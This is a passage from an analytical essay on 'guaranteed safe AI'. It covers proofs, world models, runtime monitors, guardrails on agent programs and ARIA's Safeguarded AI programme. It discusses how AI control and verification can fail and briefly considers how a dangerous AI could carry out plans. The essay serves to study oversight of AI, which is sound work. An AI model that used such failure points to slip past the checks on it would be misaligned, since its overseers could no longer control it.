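Dickson says the supporters believe that proofs can guarantee a failure rate of zero for complex systems in the physical world. In a comment on the essay, Martinez Suñe replies that guaranteed safe AI does not depend on this, because a specification may allow some probability of harm. The correction is fair for Dalrymple and colleagues, although Tegmark and Omohundro's language suggests the belief Dickson describes. Dickson's main point still holds, because a probability calculated from a model is, like a proof, a statement about the model.

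Both sides of the debate use bridges as an example. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later reduced failures to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. Dickson notes that structural engineers treat the results of their models as estimates. The history is good evidence that imperfect models can make structures much safer, but not that a model can guarantee safety, because engineers also rely on safety margins and inspections.

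Dickson also argues that nobody can measure the starting state of the real world accurately enough for a strong proof. Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this. They write that even a perfect theory of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because the answer depends on the state of human cells. They propose to infer such facts from data and to allow cautiously for what remains unknown.

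This reply works well for a car, because the proof needs only a range that contains the true distance and speed, and sensors can supply one. It works less well when small differences in the starting state grow quickly. Verification of the seed-shaped glider failed when several of its six variables had uncertain starting values, and a human cell has vastly more variables.

### Does a cautious model need the details?

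Dickson's most detailed example is a proof that a DNA sequence is harmless. He argues that precisely predicting how a new virus affects people would require simulating the virus and a whole human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds raises the same objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, and estimates that the missing biology would take something like a thousand years of progress.

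Supporters can reply that a model can be crude and still sound if it errs on the side of caution. The usual model of a braking car, for example, ignores the chemistry of rubber and assumes only a minimum braking strength. Similarly, a DNA synthesis machine could reject every sequence on a list of known pathogens, and proving that it does so would not require simulating cells.

This reply works for the list but does not cover new pathogens, which are Dickson's concern. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose something broader, an AI system that verifies whether the risk from any given sequence stays below a limit. Without detailed biology, that system could be cautious only by refusing everything not already known to be safe, which would block much of the research it is meant to help. Dickson overstates his case in demanding a full simulation, because biologists can often recognise danger without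 one. But their experience comes from known organisms, so it gives the least protection against someone who designs an unfamiliar one.

People are even harder to cover with a cautious model. Nora Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 paper, answers Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, where a commenter asks how anyone could produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. Physics limits what a driver can do in the next three seconds, but no comparable law limits how a reader might react to a message. A model that allowed every reaction would include harmful ones, so the verifier could not approve any message. If the modeller excluded unlikely reactions, the proof would depend on a psychological theory that nobody has established.

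Supporters therefore have the stronger case for machines with a narrow task and known physical limits, and critics for systems whose main effects come through biology or persuasion. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for this difference by suggesting strict models for sensors and weaker ones for social effects. They expect quick partial successes from narrow devices, such as AI chips that provably work only in a permitted area.

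### Can monitors catch a wrong model?

Another commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* supports monitoring but calls it pointless for anyone who believes they have a guarantee. The objection is mistaken if the guarantee is conditional, like Seshia's proof about passing slower cars, because a monitor can check whether the condition holds. It does apply to anyone who advertises the proof as a guarantee about the world without mentioning the condition.

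A warning also has to come early enough to prevent the harm. Backup brakes can stop a car, but nobody can recall a virus after its release or make a reader forget a message. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a literature review, adds that a monitor on a physical machine must check whether the estimate of the machine's state is reliable. A monitor that used the hallway car's lidar, for example, might miss the same reflective walls.

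### Is a good enough world model possible at all?

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model. They reply that an AI system could endanger humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would require accurate world models, so such models must be possible. This inference is weak because a dangerous AI system needs to predict the results of only one workable plan and can correct its mistakes along the way, whereas a safety proof has to cover every plan the system might choose. The system's knowledge of the world might also be in a form that no person could audit.

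They also reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a strong argument for writing the assumptions down. They then conclude that if no sufficiently accurate model is possible, presumably nobody can ensure safety in any way. That depends on how much certainty is needed to "ensure" safety. For example, counting successful runs can bound a robot's failure rate without a world model, as long as conditions stay the same.

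A newer objection comes from the theory of computation. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (November 2026) considers a guardrail program that controls which programs an AI agent may run. The guardrail is sound if it blocks every dangerous program and complete if it blocks only dangerous ones. The paper proves that, except in trivial cases, no guardrail can be both when the danger lies in what programs compute. It also proves that no finite list of forbidden programs is sound, because there are infinitely many dangerous ones.

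These results are a good reason not to rely on lists of forbidden commands, but they don't justify the paper's title. A guardrail that runs only programs with a valid safety proof can be sound. It will also block some harmless programs that nobody has proved safe, just as existing verifiers return "unknown" for some safe controllers. The theorem doesn't establish how many useful programs such a guardrail would allow, and the practical value of guaranteed safe AI depends on that number.

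### What ARIA has built

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding a £59 million programme, *Safeguarded AI*, to turn these ideas into tools. It began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. The original plan centred on a gatekeeper, a workflow that would allow an AI system's output to be used only after verification. ARIA (2024) wanted applications that would show that guaranteed safe AI can add economic value. In April 2025, ARIA (2025) still planned to demonstrate the workflow in physical settings such as energy, transport and healthcare.

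That autumn, ARIA cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised machine learning and moved the money to verification tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA then made cybersecurity the main application and dropped a planned second funding call for physical systems, but let the first round of projects finish.

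Ammann has since taken over as director. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, she writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. She still wants to move on to physical systems as the tools mature. As evidence that verification can work outside the laboratory, she cites HACMS, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA. Its formally verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. This is impressive for software security, but the proofs covered the software and not the helicopter's flight.

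By December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme was inviting teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. The teams would work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group would attack each finished system. ARIA had not yet announced the winners of an earlier cybersecurity call that closed in July.

The first round of applications has produced some results related to physical systems. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* project uses trial-and-error learning to coordinate devices such as electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the power grid. Its 2026 results include a coordination method that accounts for network limits and uncertainty, and a demonstration that data centres could help stabilise the grid by capping their processors' power use. PSAL Oxford does not claim a proved safety guarantee for either. Another team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical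 supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved.

ARIA also funds 22 theory projects to define common languages for world models, specifications, neural controllers and proofs. Komendantskaya, who worked on the seed-shaped glider, co-leads one of them. These languages could make it easier to combine a battery model with a grid model and to identify the assumptions in each. Ammann expects that as AI systems take over finding proofs, people will have to concentrate on auditing the specifications and assumptions. For a power grid, somebody still has to compare the assumptions about how households use electricity during a cold spell with how they actually use it.
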